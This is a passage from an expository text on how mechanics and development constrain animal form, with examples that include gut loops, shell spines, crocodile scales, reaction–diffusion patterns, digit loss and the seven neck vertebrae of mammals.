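*On the growth and form of the gut* (Savin, Kurpios and colleagues, 2011) showed that the gut's loops depend on its attachment to the mesentery, a sheet of tissue. When the researchers removed the gut and mesentery together, the loops stayed as they were, so crowding in the body cavity was not holding them in place. Cells divided at the same rate all along the gut and all along the mesentery, so the loops did not come from extra growth at the bends. When the researchers cut the mesentery away, the gut straightened and the mesentery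 shrank, because the mesentery had been under tension and had been compressing the gut. They also separated part of the gut from its mesentery in living embryos on day four, before any loops had formed. By day twelve that part had no normal loops, while the gut on either side had looped as usual.

They then built a rubber model by stitching a silicone tube along the edge of a stretched latex sheet. When they released the sheet, it contracted and the tube folded into loops very similar to those in a chick's gut.

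The size of the loops is a compromise. Short loops bend the tube sharply, while long ones stretch a large area of mesentery. Let λ be the length of tube in one complete loop, A the height of the wave, and ε = A/λ the strain in the sheet. The stretched area is roughly λ², so a sheet of thickness h and stiffness E_m stores energy of about

E_m h ε² λ².

The curvature of the tube is about A/λ², or ε/λ. Bending energy goes as the square of the curvature times the length, so the tube stores about

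E_t I ε²/λ,

where E_t is its stiffness and I = π(r_o⁴ − r_i⁴)/4 depends on its outer and inner radii. The first energy rises with λ and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when λ³ is proportional to E_t I/(E_m h). Simulations and the rubber models supplied the missing factor:

λ ≈ 36 (E_t I / E_m h)^(1/3).

A similar argument for fully formed loops gives their radius of curvature, R ≈ 4 (E_t I / E_m h ε₀²)^(1/3), where ε₀ is the effective strain caused by the difference in growth.

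In a twelve-day chick, the gut has an outer radius of 209 µm, an inner radius of 72 µm and a stiffness of 5.6 kilopascals. The mesentery is 8 µm thick and much stiffer, at 156 kilopascals. With these values, the formula gives loops 6.8 mm long, compared with a measured length of 5.6 ± 1.2 mm. Savin and colleagues repeated the measurements in other species and obtained these results.

| Embryo | Loops, observed / predicted | Loop length in mm, observed / predicted | Radius in mm, observed / predicted |
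|---|---|---|---|
| Chick, day 8 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 4.6 / 6.1 | 1.4 / 1.6 |
| Chick, day 12 | 9.0 / 7.3 | 5.6 / 6.8 | 1.5 / 1.7 |
| Chick, day 16 | 15.0 / 17.5 | 9.5 / 8.1 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Quail, day 12 | 9.0 / 10.0 | 4.6 / 4.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Zebra finch, day 13 | 5.5 / 5.3 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| Mouse, day 16.5 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 6.0 / 6.4 | 0.7 / 1.0 |

The predicted radius is too large for the finch and the mouse. Otherwise the match is good, and it is convincing because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the guts. The measured stiffness of the mesentery is uncertain by 40 to 50%, but the cube root reduces the effect of this uncertainty. If the true stiffness were 50% higher, the predicted loops would be only 13% shorter.

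The same law holds in birds and mammals, but stiffness, thickness and difference in growth vary between species. A quail is smaller than a chicken, but its mesentery pulls about five times as hard, so its loops are shorter and the two birds have the same number of loops. The pattern is also hard to alter, because loop length depends on the cube root of the ratio of the tube's resistance to bending to the sheet's resistance to stretching. A lineage would need an eightfold increase in that ratio to double the length of its loops. The direction in which the whole gut rotates in the body depends on differences between the left and right sides of the early mesentery, not on the mechanics of loop formation.

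### Spines and ridges on shells

Buckling may also explain why so many molluscs have spines. The mantle, a thin elastic tissue, secretes the shell while sticking to its edge. *The mechanical basis of morphogenesis and convergent evolution of spiny seashells* (Chirat, Moulton and Goriely, 2013) presents a model in which spines begin when the mantle grows longer than this edge and so buckles. New shell then hardens in the buckled shape and becomes the edge for the next round of growth, so a small bulge can grow into a spine.

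At each step the mantle takes the shape that minimizes

∫ (½Bκ² + ½Kd²) ds,

where κ is its curvature, B its resistance to bending, d its distance from the old edge and K the strength of the attachment. The first term penalizes sharp bends and the second penalizes moving away from the old edge. The mantle must also fit in its extra length, so it cannot simply lie flat.

The model produces only broad, rounded spines when the mantle is uniform. Long, narrow spines need a sharply curved tip, which takes too much energy to form unless the mantle bends more easily there. Chirat and colleagues therefore made the middle of the mantle less stiff. By varying only this softening and the growth rate, they obtained shapes resembling the spines of four species from one family of sea snails.

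Chirat and colleagues report spines in at least 82 genera of living and fossil molluscs, including snails, clams, ammonites and nautiloids. Brachiopods have similar hollow spines and also build their shells with an elastic mantle. Biologists usually explain spines as a defence against predators that crush shells. Chirat and colleagues accept that this may be why spines persist, but point out that selection can only favour spines once some animals have them. If an elastic mantle tends to buckle whenever it has a burst of extra growth, it is much less surprising that spines have appeared so often.

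The model is less well tested than the one for the gut. The researchers chose the pattern of softening themselves and call for measurements of the mantle's stiffness at different places. Other work has found that different zones of the mantle secrete different proteins, which is indirect support.

In *Hierarchical mechanical patterns in morphogenesis*, Moulton, Goriely and Chirat (2025) extended the approach to the ridges that run along many snail shells. As the shell widens, a smaller ridge appears between two large ones, and still smaller ones then appear in the gaps. If 1 stands for the largest ridges, the sequence goes from 1.1 to 1.2.1 to 1.3.2.3.1. In their model, this happens when two attached layers both grow, one is always longer than the other, and the longer layer gradually adapts to the wrinkles it already has. The same sequence occurs in mushroom gills, the veins of some leaves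 and the teeth of some fish. They suggest a common rule, though they note that hardly anyone has studied how some of these structures develop. It is too early to say that all of them form by buckling.

### Crocodile heads

The scales on a crocodile's face are irregular polygons that look like cracked mud. Their pattern differs between the left and right sides of the face and from one animal to another. In 2013 Milinkovitch and colleagues proposed that the pattern forms when the skin cracks. Science in the Classroom's *Cracking the armor* reproduces their paper with explanatory notes.

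Each scale on a crocodile's body, as in other reptiles, starts as a small patch of skin where particular genes are active. Milinkovitch and colleagues found no such patches for the scales on the crocodile's head. Many edges between these scales stopped without meeting another edge, and many others met at right angles, as happens when a new crack runs into an old one. In a foam, by contrast, walls meet at 120° and never end in the middle of a bubble. The edges also avoided the small pressure sensors that form in the skin before the scales do. The researchers suggested that the fast-growing jaw stretched the skin until it cracked, while cells dividing in the grooves kept the surface whole.

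A later study from the same laboratory overturned this explanation. In *Self-organized patterning of crocodile head scales by compressive folding*, Santos-Durán, Cooper and colleagues (2024) considered the opposite possibility, that the skin outgrows the tissue underneath and folds because it is compressed. Making the skin grow more would distinguish the two explanations, because extra growth should relax a stretched skin, so that fewer grooves form, but should compress an already compressed skin further, so that more folds form.

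They injected Nile crocodile embryos three times, at three-day intervals, with EGF, a protein that makes the outer layer of skin grow and harden. Three days after the last injection, the treated heads had many extra folds, and the sides of the jaws looked like the surface of a brain. Higher doses produced more folding. They found no extra cell division at the tips of the advancing grooves, although the cracking explanation required it. In the treated embryos that hatched, the folds had partly settled into polygons much smaller than usual, about the same relative size as those of a spectacled caiman.

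This is strong evidence for compression, but EGF increases both growth and stiffness, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Santos-Durán and colleagues also simulated the folding, using measurements of the skin, bone and collagen fibres. They used a computer search to find the values of stiffness and growth that best reproduced the real pattern, so a close match is weaker evidence than it was for the gut, where every value was measured. The result for the treated embryos is better evidence, because the search matched them by increasing the stiffness and growth of the outer skin, as EGF does.

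Simulations with different stiffness and growth could produce patterns like those of the Nile crocodile, marsh crocodile, spectacled caiman and American alligator. Collagen fibres run across the top of the snout, where the scales are long and narrow, and these long scales did not form in simulations without the fibres. Differences between lineages can thus determine the size and general shape of the scales, while the exact position of each edge seems to depend largely on chance.

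Loose ends and right-angled junctions appear in both the folding simulations and cracked materials, so the pattern alone was not enough to tell whether folding or cracking had produced it. Both explanations relied on generic physics.

### Reaction–diffusion

Hairs, feathers and most scales get their spacing at least partly from chemistry. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed how two substances that react and diffuse can turn an almost uniform tissue into a regular pattern. In the best-known version, one substance is an activator, which promotes its own production and that of the other. The other is an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. If u and v are their concentrations, then

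∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + D_u ∇²u

∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + D_v ∇²v.

The functions f and g describe the reactions, D_u and D_v are the diffusion coefficients, and ∇² measures how far a concentration falls below that of its surroundings.

Suppose that the tissue starts in a uniform steady state, and let u and v now stand for small departures from it. The reactions are then approximately

f = au − bv and g = cu − dv,

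with a, b, c and d all positive. Without diffusion, small disturbances die away as long as a < d and bc > ad. A pattern can form only if diffusion upsets this stable state, which seems odd, because diffusion normally evens things out.

It can happen when the inhibitor diffuses much faster. A small peak of activator makes more of itself and also makes inhibitor. The activator stays near the peak while much of the inhibitor spreads away, so the peak grows and the inhibitor prevents other peaks from forming nearby. To find the exact condition, take a disturbance shaped like a wave, cos(kx), with wavelength λ = 2π/k. Diffusion reduces it at a rate of D_u k² for the activator and D_v k² for the inhibitor. The wave grows if

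D_u D_v k⁴ − (aD_v − dD_u)k² + (bc − ad) < 0,

and some value of k satisfies this only if

aD_v − dD_u > 2√(D_u D_v (bc − ad)).

Since a is smaller than d, D_v must be larger than D_u. For example, if a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1.5, the tissue stays uniform unless the inhibitor diffuses more than 4.5 times as fast as the activator.

The same inequality explains the fixed wavelength. The k⁴ term is large for short waves, which diffusion smooths out. For long waves the last term dominates, because the inhibitor cannot spread far enough to get away from such a broad peak. Only waves of intermediate length grow. Where a pattern first becomes possible, that length is

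λ = 2π (D_u D_v / (bc − ad))^(1/4).

If the values above are rates per 1,000 seconds and the activator diffuses at 1 µm² per second, the pattern repeats about every 0.34 mm. This spacing does not depend on the size of the tissue, so tissue twice as long has room for twice as many stripes. The lineage can change the spacing by changing the rates of reaction and diffusion. Doubling it takes a fourfold increase in both diffusion coefficients or a fourfold decrease in all the reaction rates.

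These equations describe only how a pattern begins. Whether it becomes spots or stripes on a broad surface depends on how the reactions behave at higher concentrations. Reaction–diffusion may also space the digits in a limb bud, although their number and order depend on the lineage. Regular stripes alone do not show that reaction–diffusion produced them, since the fruit fly embryo places many of its stripes individually.

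### Spotted bodies and striped tails

In the 1980s the mathematical biologist James Murray used this theory to explain why many spotted cats, such as the cheetah, have tails that are spotted near the body and ringed near the tip. He also argued that a striped animal can't have a spotted tail.

The embryonic tail can be modelled as a cylinder. A pattern that varies around it has to join up with itself, so a whole number of wavelengths must fit into the circumference. If the circumference is smaller than the shortest wavelength that can grow, the pattern can vary only along the tail, which produces rings. For example, if the shortest wavelength is 1 mm and the circumference shrinks steadily from 3 mm at the base to 0.5 mm at the tip, spots are possible along the first four-fifths of the tail and only rings along the last fifth.

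An animal with a striped body and a spotted tail would need a pattern that varies around the narrow tail but not around the wide body. Geometry rules out spots on a sufficiently thin tail, but not on a body wide enough for stripes. The relevant widths are those of the embryo when the pattern forms. Murray noted that the genet, a small relative of the mongooses, has a thin embryonic tail of nearly constant width, and the adult's tail is ringed along its whole length.

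The argument assumes that the same chemistry operates at the same time in the body and the tail, but a lineage could evolve a difference between them. The ring-tailed lemur has a plain back and a ringed tail, which the simplest version of the model does not explain. Murray's rule is therefore best understood as a strong bias. It is also less certain than the law for gut loops, because it relies on the form of the pattern rather than on measured reaction rates.

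### Chemistry and folding in the same skin

An animal can form scales by both chemical patterning and folding. Cooper, Jahanbakhsh and Milinkovitch (2025), in *Chemical and mechanical patterning of tortoise skin scales occur in different regions*, found that scales around the edge of a tortoise's head begin as patches of gene activity, as most scales do. The skin on top of the head has no such patches and instead folds into irregular shapes like those on a crocodile. In the sulcata tortoise, the folds spread across the top of the head at about the time the skull there hardens and gives the growing skin a stiff base to fold against.

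Cooper and colleagues conclude that this folding probably arose in a common ancestor of tortoises, crocodiles and birds, and that birds later lost it. This is possible, but a shared trait is weak evidence of common ancestry when a generic process can produce it. If skin folds whenever it is stiff enough and outgrows the tissue beneath it, tortoises and crocodiles could easily have evolved folding separately, as different molluscs seem to have evolved spines.

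Birds do not normally use folding to form the small scales under their feet, but experiments can still produce the physical conditions for it. In chickens, a chemical pattern normally sets the positions of these scales. *Exacerbated sonic hedgehog signalling promotes a transition from chemical pre-patterning* (2025) reports that when researchers briefly boosted one signalling pathway in chick embryos on day 12 or 13, the chemical pattern disappeared, the skin became stiffer and grew more, and it folded into a maze of ridges. The same treatment on day 11 turned the scales into feathers.

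### What evolution can adjust

In *Physical control of tissue morphogenesis across scales*, Stooke-Vaughan and Campàs (2018) argue that an embryo can form a tissue into "virtually any desired shape", even though physical laws limit how forces travel through the tissue and where new material can go. Cells can do this, they say, by varying growth, the forces they generate, and the properties of the material from place to place.

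Bird beaks support this view, because their shape depends largely on where cells divide. A narrow zone of growth produces the slender beak of a chicken, a wider one produces a duck's bill, and one further back and higher up produces the curved beak of a cockatoo. *Morphogens in the evolution of size, shape and patterning* reports that extra BMP4, a signalling protein, made the beaks of chick embryos larger, while blocking BMP made them smaller.

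The gut is different because the tube and the mesentery grow evenly along their length. No local differences specify where each loop goes, so a few overall properties determine the entire pattern. Physics therefore constrains form more tightly where growth is uniform, and a lineage could loosen the constraint by evolving finer control over where its cells divide.

Similar organs can also form by different physical means. Andrews and Priya (2024), in *The Mechanics of Building Functional Organs*, compare how the straight tube of the early heart bends into a loop. In mice, growth between constrained ends makes the tube buckle. In zebrafish, the heart still loops when researchers stop its cells from dividing or remove it from the body, because contractile forces within its cells twist it. A recent study of chicks points instead to cells changing places unequally on the left and right. The looped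 heart's resemblance to the gut, which loops by buckling, therefore doesn't show that the heart forms the same way.

A study published in 2026 compared the larvae of cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and corals, to learn how these mechanical properties evolve. According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), three properties explain the differences in shape: the geometry of the mouth, the fibres that lengthen the body, and a region near the base that resists bending. The researchers call a combination of such properties a "mechanotype". In the University of Geneva's *Mechanical forces drive the diversity of life*, one of the researchers, Aissam Ikmi, says that comparing genomes can identify genes linked to shape but cannot predict the final form.

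The review *Mechanical mechanisms of morphogenesis as potential substrates for evolutionary change* (Ghosh, Kuyyamudi and colleagues, 2025) treats mechanical processes as something that evolution may act on. A second review, *The interplay of tissue mechanics and gene regulatory networks in the evolution* (2025), proposes that networks of genes control individual cells while physical self-organization shapes the tissue as a whole, and suggests that development may need both to evolve at all. The gut fits this description well, since cells affect the stiffness and growth of each tissue, and the mechanics of the two tissues together produce the loops.

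Some lineages have evolved ways to prevent buckling. In a fruit fly embryo, dividing cells in the head and the lengthening trunk push towards each other. Vellutini, Cuenca and colleagues (2025) found in *Patterned invagination prevents mechanical instability during gastrulation* that a deep fold between the head and trunk, the cephalic furrow, relieves the pressure and keeps the surrounding tissue from buckling. Genes determine where this fold forms. A companion study, *Divergent evolutionary strategies pre-empt tissue collision in gastrulation*, found the furrow only in one large group of flies, the Cyclorrhapha. The pattern of cell division that creates the pressure seems to have evolved at about the same time as the furrow, and it is unclear which came first. If the pressure came first, early members of the group may have survived only where conditions kept the stress low, for instance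 where cold slowed their development.

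## Constraints from a lineage's own way of developing

The cephalic furrow occurs in only one large group of flies, although physics would allow other insects to fold the same tissue in the same place. Many limits on form likewise apply only within one group, because its embryos either rarely produce the alternatives or die when they do.

### Which toes disappear

Frogs and salamanders typically have five toes on each hind foot, but some species in both groups have evolved fewer. Salamanders tend to lose the fifth and fourth toes, counting from the inner side of the foot, while frogs tend to lose the first.

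Alberch and his colleague Gale looked for the cause in the limb bud, the small bulge on an embryo or larva that grows into a limb. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) describes their test. If the number of cells in the bud determines how many toes form, a drug that stops cells dividing should reduce the number of toes, and the missing toes should be the ones that species in the same group have lost during evolution.

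Alberch and Gale used the drug colchicine on the African clawed frog and on the axolotl, a Mexican salamander. According to Cao and colleagues, Alberch and Gale anesthetized each larva, laid it left side up in a hollow in paraffin wax, and covered its head and tail with damp paper to keep them from drying out. They then pricked the left limb bud in four places with a tungsten needle so that the drug would soak in quickly. Earlier researchers had focused on the external size of limbs after such treatment, but Alberch and Gale followed each piece of the skeleton as it formed.

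The treated frogs mostly lost the first toe, and the treated axolotls lost the fifth and fourth. Gilbert notes that the treated axolotl feet closely resembled those of salamander species whose limb buds are naturally small. Zhu and Tabin (2023) point out in *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* that the order in which toes form explains the difference, because the last toe to form is the first to be lost in both groups. *Skeletal Morphogenesis of Microbrachis and Hyloplesion*, a study of fossil amphibians, gives the usual orders of toe formation.

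| | Frogs | Salamanders |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which digits form | 4, then 5 or 3, then 2, then 1 | 2 and 1, then 3, 4, 5 |
| Digits lost after colchicine | 1 | 5 and 4 |
| Digits lost in evolution | 1 | 5 and 4 |

A narrow limb bud has room for fewer digits if reaction–diffusion spaces them, and the early digits may use up the cells that the last one needs. Many different mutations could therefore remove the same toe by leaving the bud with too few cells. One might slow cell division, and another might change how cells stick together or migrate.

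Selection could also explain the pattern if frogs had less use for the inner toe and salamanders for the outer ones. The experiment counts against this, because the treated larvae lost the same toes without any selection for a particular kind of foot. However, the experiment used only one species from each group, and the bones within the toes followed the evolutionary pattern less closely than whole toes did.

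Galis and other colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that evolution usually removes a digit by destroying a rudiment that has already formed, and that embryos keep making five rudiments because changing that number does harm elsewhere. Horses and cows, for example, still begin with five clumps of cells in each foot. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Alberch and Gale were asking why one group loses inner toes and the other outer ones, which the objection does not explain. They add that a rudiment may stop growing because it has too few dividing cells. The reply is fair about the order in which toes are lost, but it does not show how closely a drug that prevents toes from forming matches what happened in evolution.

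Newer work supports the importance of early cells but shows that the rule has limits. *Single-cell profiling of penta- and tetradactyl mouse limb buds identifies mesenchymal progenitors* traces the loss of digits in mutant mice, and in the evolution of pigs, to changes in groups of cells in the early limb bud. The mutant mice lost the second digit, although the first usually forms last in mammals. A shortage of cells across the whole bud may remove digits in a fixed order, but a mutation that affects one part of the bud need not follow that order.

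Salamanders form their digits in an order unique among living four-limbed vertebrates. Some fossil amphibians from more than 250 million years ago had digits that hardened in a similar order (2, 3, 1, 4, 5), so salamanders may have inherited their order from much older ancestors.

### The bones of fingers and toes

Phalanges are the small bones within a finger or toe. A human thumb has two, and each of the other fingers has three. Most bones can evolve in size fairly independently of one another, but phalanges seem to change together.

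In *Developmental bias in the evolution of phalanges*, Kavanagh, Shoval and colleagues (2013) measured the bones of the digits within populations of two bird species. Some digits had bones of nearly equal size, and others had bones that shrank steeply towards the tip, but the relative sizes of successive bones were predictable in both cases. Suppose, for illustration, that each bone is shorter than the one before by the same fraction. If the first two measure 10 and 8 mm, the next two must measure 6.4 and about 5.1 mm. A digit with bones of 10, 4, 9 and 6 mm would break this rule.

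The way a digit forms helps to explain this. Kavanagh and Tabin, in *A Developmental Model for the Evolution of Size Proportions*, describe how its phalanges come from a single clump of cells that lengthens and divides into segments one after another. The position of each new joint sets the segment's initial size, which predicts the size of the finished bone. Grall, Feregrino and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation*, attribute the joints to a reaction–diffusion system. They note that a digit can have from one joint, as in the human thumb, to more than ten, as in some whales. The number of bones can therefore vary widely even though their proportions vary little.

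To test whether the bones depended on one another, the researchers placed small foil barriers in the developing toes of chick embryos to keep signals from reaching the growing tip. According to *Research gains toehold on skeletal evolution* (University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, 2013), the next joint formed in a different place, and the change carried on through the rest of the toe. A barrier in the metatarsal, the long bone in the sole of the foot, altered only that bone. The dependence therefore starts at the base of the toe and does not include the whole foot.

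Kavanagh and colleagues then compared species from six major lineages, including the oldest fossils with toe bones. Almost all of them fell in the same narrow range, from bones of nearly equal size to bones that decrease steeply in size. From the sizes of two phalanges, the researchers could predict the sizes of the others with confidence, even in animals with more than 15.

Birds of prey are an exception, with unusually long bones near the tips of their toes. *A functional framework for interpreting phalangeal form* (2023) adds parrots, woodpeckers, sloths, bats and colugos (gliding mammals) to the exceptions. In all these groups, the bone at the base of the digit has become shorter and bones further out have become longer. Kavanagh and colleagues point out that even with these exceptions, real digits occupy a small part of the possible morphospace.

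The university's account suggests that grasping animals could evolve new proportions because they no longer needed their toes for walking. If that is right, selection for walking must have helped keep other animals within the usual range, and the comparison between species overstates the effect of development alone. The chick experiments are better evidence for a developmental constraint because they show that changing one joint affects the bones beyond it, which should make some combinations of sizes much harder to produce than others.

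### Seven neck vertebrae

*Evolution of the vertebral formulae in mammals* (2005) plotted the vertebral counts from Richard Owen's 1853 catalogue of the museum of the Royal College of Surgeons on a modern family tree of mammals. Almost all the mammals had seven neck vertebrae. The number between the neck and the pelvis also varied surprisingly little. It was 19 in many groups, including all the marsupials and egg-laying mammals, and 20 in most carnivores. The study concludes that these numbers follow ancestry more closely than they would if selection alone had set them.

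That comparison does not explain why the neck is harder to change than the rest of the spine. The best evidence comes from people who begin to develop a different number of neck vertebrae. About 1% of people have a cervical rib, a small rib on the seventh vertebra. Ribs normally grow on chest vertebrae, so the seventh vertebra has partly become a chest vertebra, and the neck in effect has slightly fewer than seven vertebrae.

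Galis reports that about half of the fetuses and infants that die have cervical ribs, and that about 90% of individuals with such a rib are dead at birth. By this reckoning, about 8% of human conceptions end in death after a disturbance at the stage when the organs first form. These figures are consistent with each other. Out of 1,000 conceptions, 80 would die with a cervical rib and about 80 without one. About 8 of the 840 survivors would have the rib, so about 80 of the 88 who developed it, or roughly nine in ten, would have died. A mutation that always came with this mortality would disappear from a population very quickly.

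A cervical rib usually occurs with defects of the heart, nervous system, kidneys or other organs, and the rib itself does not kill the fetus. It is also associated with childhood cancer. In a study of about 1,300 dead fetuses and infants, those with cervical ribs were more likely to have defects in left–right arrangement and along the midline of the body. In about 98% of the cases where the division of the spine into segments had gone wrong, the neck or another part of the spine had also changed its identity.

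These defects occur together because the embryo does several things at once. Tissue on either side of the future spinal cord divides into blocks, one after another from head to tail, which later form the vertebrae. At about the same time, a family of genes called Hox genes gives each block its identity as neck, chest or lower back. The signals that coordinate these two processes also help keep the left and right sides matched and guide migrating cells, so a disturbance strong enough to move the boundary between neck and chest is likely to affect much else.

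If this explanation is right, the number of vertebrae should be easier to change when the embryo sets it later. People with an unusual number of chest vertebrae fit this prediction, since they do not have significantly more congenital abnormalities than other people. Long-necked birds and reptiles also fit it. Their embryos set the boundary between neck and chest at a later stage, and the number of neck vertebrae varies even among swans, from 22 to 25.

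The human evidence consists only of associations. It shows that whatever usually changes the neck also causes other damage, but a rare mutation might change the neck alone. Sloths and manatees must have survived a change somehow. Manatees have six neck vertebrae, and sloths have either more or fewer than seven, depending on the species. Both often have skeletal abnormalities like those of people with cervical ribs, which suggests that the usual side effects still occur but do less harm. Galis attributes this to their very low activity, and perhaps to low rates of cancer. This is plausible, but low activity can only make a change possible, since koalas are also slow and have the usual seven.

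### Cells that divide or specialize

The most widespread constraint of this sort is that differentiated cells in animals normally do not divide. These are cells that have specialized for a particular job, such as nerve or muscle cells. The body replaces them, if it can, from less specialized cells.

In 1898 Henneguy and Lenhossék independently noticed that they had never seen a cell with a cilium divide. A cilium is a hair-like projection that grows from part of the cell's centrosome, a small structure that organizes microtubules. When a cell divides, it copies its centrosome, and the two copies form the poles of the spindle, the framework of microtubules that separates the chromosomes. Both concluded that the centrosome could not serve a cilium and a spindle at the same time.

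In 1987 the biologist Leo Buss extended this idea to all differentiated cells, assuming that specialization usually involves a cilium or some other structure built from microtubules. He thought that animals had inherited a single organizing centre from their one-celled ancestors and had never been able to add a second. He wrote that "evolution can only yield variants of that which it has already produced". Some single-celled organisms, including certain green algae, have several such centres and can swim while they divide, so the limit does not apply to all cells.

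Bell objected in 1989 that animal cells make a second centrosome every time they divide, so they can hardly lack the ability to produce one. Later experiments raised further problems for Buss's account, because cells can form a spindle after researchers remove their centrosomes, and differentiated cells often organize microtubules from several sites other than the centrosome.

Galis, Metz and van Alphen accept that an animal cell can make an extra centrosome, but argue that this usually does serious damage. The spindle can end up with more than two poles and pull the chromosomes in too many directions, leaving the new cells with the wrong number. Those cells may die, and in flies and mice extra centrosomes can lead to cancer. Cells can divide without any centrosome, but they make more errors. The other organizing centres in a differentiated cell do not solve the problem either, because they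 arrange microtubules for the cell's specialized work rather than into a spindle with two poles.

Most cells also cannot do without a cilium, because they use it to receive signals that control their growth, movement and specialization. Biologists did not realize until the 1990s that nearly all animal cells have one, and many thought it was a useless leftover. The cilium seems to block division while it is in place, and a cell draws it back in before dividing. Some cells, such as those that sweep mucus out of the airways, have hundreds of cilia and have made a base for each one. They still do not divide, because they make these bases by a separate process that is part of specialization.

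This explanation is better than Buss's because it accounts for why evolution has not corrected the shortage of centrosomes. Planarians, a group of freshwater flatworms, have lost centrosomes altogether. They have only eight chromosomes, which may be easier to separate without error. Planarians can regrow a whole body from a small piece, but they do it with unspecialized stem cells spread throughout their tissues, so it is unclear whether losing the centrosome has allowed their differentiated cells to divide.

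Some researchers have reported that differentiated cells do divide, for example the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas. Galis and colleagues consider such claims controversial. They accept that a cell can divide if it first dedifferentiates, giving up its specialization, as cells do when some animals regrow a limb. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a cell has dedifferentiated if it draws in its cilium, divides and goes straight back to making insulin. If every cell that divided counted as dedifferentiated for that reason alone, the rule would be impossible to refute.

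The limit on centrosomes also affects reproduction. Animal eggs lose their own centrosome, so a fertilized egg has only the one from the sperm. A female that reproduces asexually still needs a centrosome for her eggs. Some insects assemble a new one using special structures in the egg. Females of some other species mate with males of a related species, whose sperm starts the egg dividing but contributes no genes. When a normally sexual species occasionally reproduces asexually, badly formed centrosomes can kill many of the embryos.

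### Why some steps are hard to change

Biologists use the word pleiotropy for the effect of one gene, or one change in development, on several traits. A small calculation shows why it can keep a feature the same for so long. Suppose that a mutation affects n processes and has a chance p of harming each, independently of the others. The chance that it harms none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a mutation has an independent 10% chance of harming each process it affects, it is harmless 90% of the time when it affects one process, 12% when it affects 20, and about 0.5% when it affects 50. Effects in a real embryo are not independent, but the more processes depend on one step, the harder it is to change that step without doing damage.

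The steps that the most other steps depend on sometimes come in the middle of development rather than at the start. Birds, frogs and mammals begin development in very different ways, pass through a similar stage when the main organs start to form, and then diverge again. Gilbert gives the biologist Rudolf Raff's explanation. At first, few parts of the embryo influence one another, and the cells can often compensate for a disturbance. Later, the parts influence one another in many ways, but mostly within one organ. If the lens fails to trigger the formation of the cornea, for example, only the eye suffers. In between, distant parts depend on one another, so a misplaced heart can affect the eyes.

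Experiments on rodents support this account. Toxic substances and radiation cause more deaths and abnormalities at the middle stage than earlier or later, and one disturbance often causes several defects. Very early embryos are also vulnerable to high doses, but they tend either to die or to recover almost completely, because their cells are still alike and can replace one another.

Other researchers have proposed that the middle stage stays the same for the opposite reason, that its gene networks absorb the effects of mutations. If so, abnormalities that begin at this stage should be rare, but in rodents and humans almost all major congenital abnormalities begin then, which is strong evidence against the idea. Galis and colleagues add that this buffering would let hidden mutations accumulate, which would eventually make change easier.

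Dependence on an early step limits form in two ways. In the toes, a later part depends on what the earlier ones have left for it, so some variants rarely arise. Similarly, in many centipede species the number of segments varies between individuals but is always odd, apparently because the embryo makes segments two at a time. With the neck and the centrosome, the variants do arise, but they come with damage that eliminates them. In Alberch's thought experiment, which also counts the embryos that die, necks with the wrong number of vertebrae would turn up regularly, but centipedes with an even number of segments would probably still be missing.

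The 1985 definition of developmental constraint, read strictly, covers only limits on what embryos can produce. Galis and colleagues also include the neck, because the interactions that make the change so harmful are part of development. This seems reasonable as long as it is clear that selection, acting mostly before birth, keeps the number of neck vertebrae at seven.

### How lineages have broken these constraints

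A lineage can get around a constraint by keeping the early step and undoing its result later. Cave fish that have lost their eyes still form a lens before the eye degenerates, and the foot of a horse embryo still starts with five digits. This lets the lineage lose a structure without disturbing whatever depends on its first stages. But mutations then accumulate in the later stages, so the complete structure is very unlikely to evolve again.

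Constraints may also break when animals with the harmful side effects of a developmental change can survive for a while. When *Semionotus* fishes colonized a newly formed lake in eastern North America about 200 million years ago, many had abnormal scales along their backs. The abnormalities gradually became rarer, but some became part of the normal form of new species. Galis and colleagues suggest that a new habitat with few competitors or predators gives a lineage time to evolve small changes that reduce the side effects. The fossils fit this idea but cannot show how the fishes' development changed.

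Pets give more direct evidence of what happens when people protect unusual animals. Extra toes are common in cats and dogs, and some dog breed standards require them, although Galis and colleagues report that about 90% of humans with an extra digit are dead at birth, usually with other defects. In cats, the extra toes usually appear on the inner side of the foot, where the last digits form, and the mutations that cause them keep cells dividing there for longer. The colchicine experiments had the reverse effect, with too little cell division removing the last toes.

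A more lasting solution is to move a step to a time when less depends on it. In mammals, birds and reptiles, limb buds form early and need signals from the blocks of tissue that will become the vertebrae. Those blocks exist only briefly, so an adult cannot repeat the process to replace a lost leg. Amphibians with a larval stage form their limbs later, and the limb buds can develop largely without these signals. Galis and colleagues think this independence is why amphibians can regrow their limbs.

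## How the two kinds are told apart in organisms, and where the division fails

Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, and the cells in nearly every epithelium average about six sides. Both numbers hardly vary, so a list of species wouldn't show that they have different causes. It takes experiments and comparisons with other groups to find out that geometry sets the average number of sides, while development keeps the number of neck vertebrae in mammals at seven.

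### Why a shared trait is not enough

Many species can share a trait that no constraint forces on them. They may have inherited it from one ancestor and selection never favoured a change, or selection may have favoured the trait several times. Kavanagh and colleagues, for instance, found that unusually long bones at the tips of the toes had evolved separately in several lineages, in some cases under selection for grasping. Someone who studied only those lineages might think that toes had to grow that way.

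Biologists therefore need to know how many times a trait evolved, which requires a family tree. Lauder (1981), in *Form and function*, gave the example of two species that have similar structures and live in similar environments. If they are each other's closest relatives, both may have kept the structure from a common ancestor, which may have lived in a quite different environment. If they are only distantly related, the structure probably evolved twice, and the resemblance needs a further explanation. By this reasoning, the thousands of mammal species with seven neck vertebrae count as one case.

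Lauder proposed testing claims of constraint by comparing related groups. If a general feature of a body limits how it can change, groups that no longer have that limit should be more varied than relatives that still do. A single comparison could fit this prediction by chance, because groups differ in many ways, so it helps to have several.

### What each test can show

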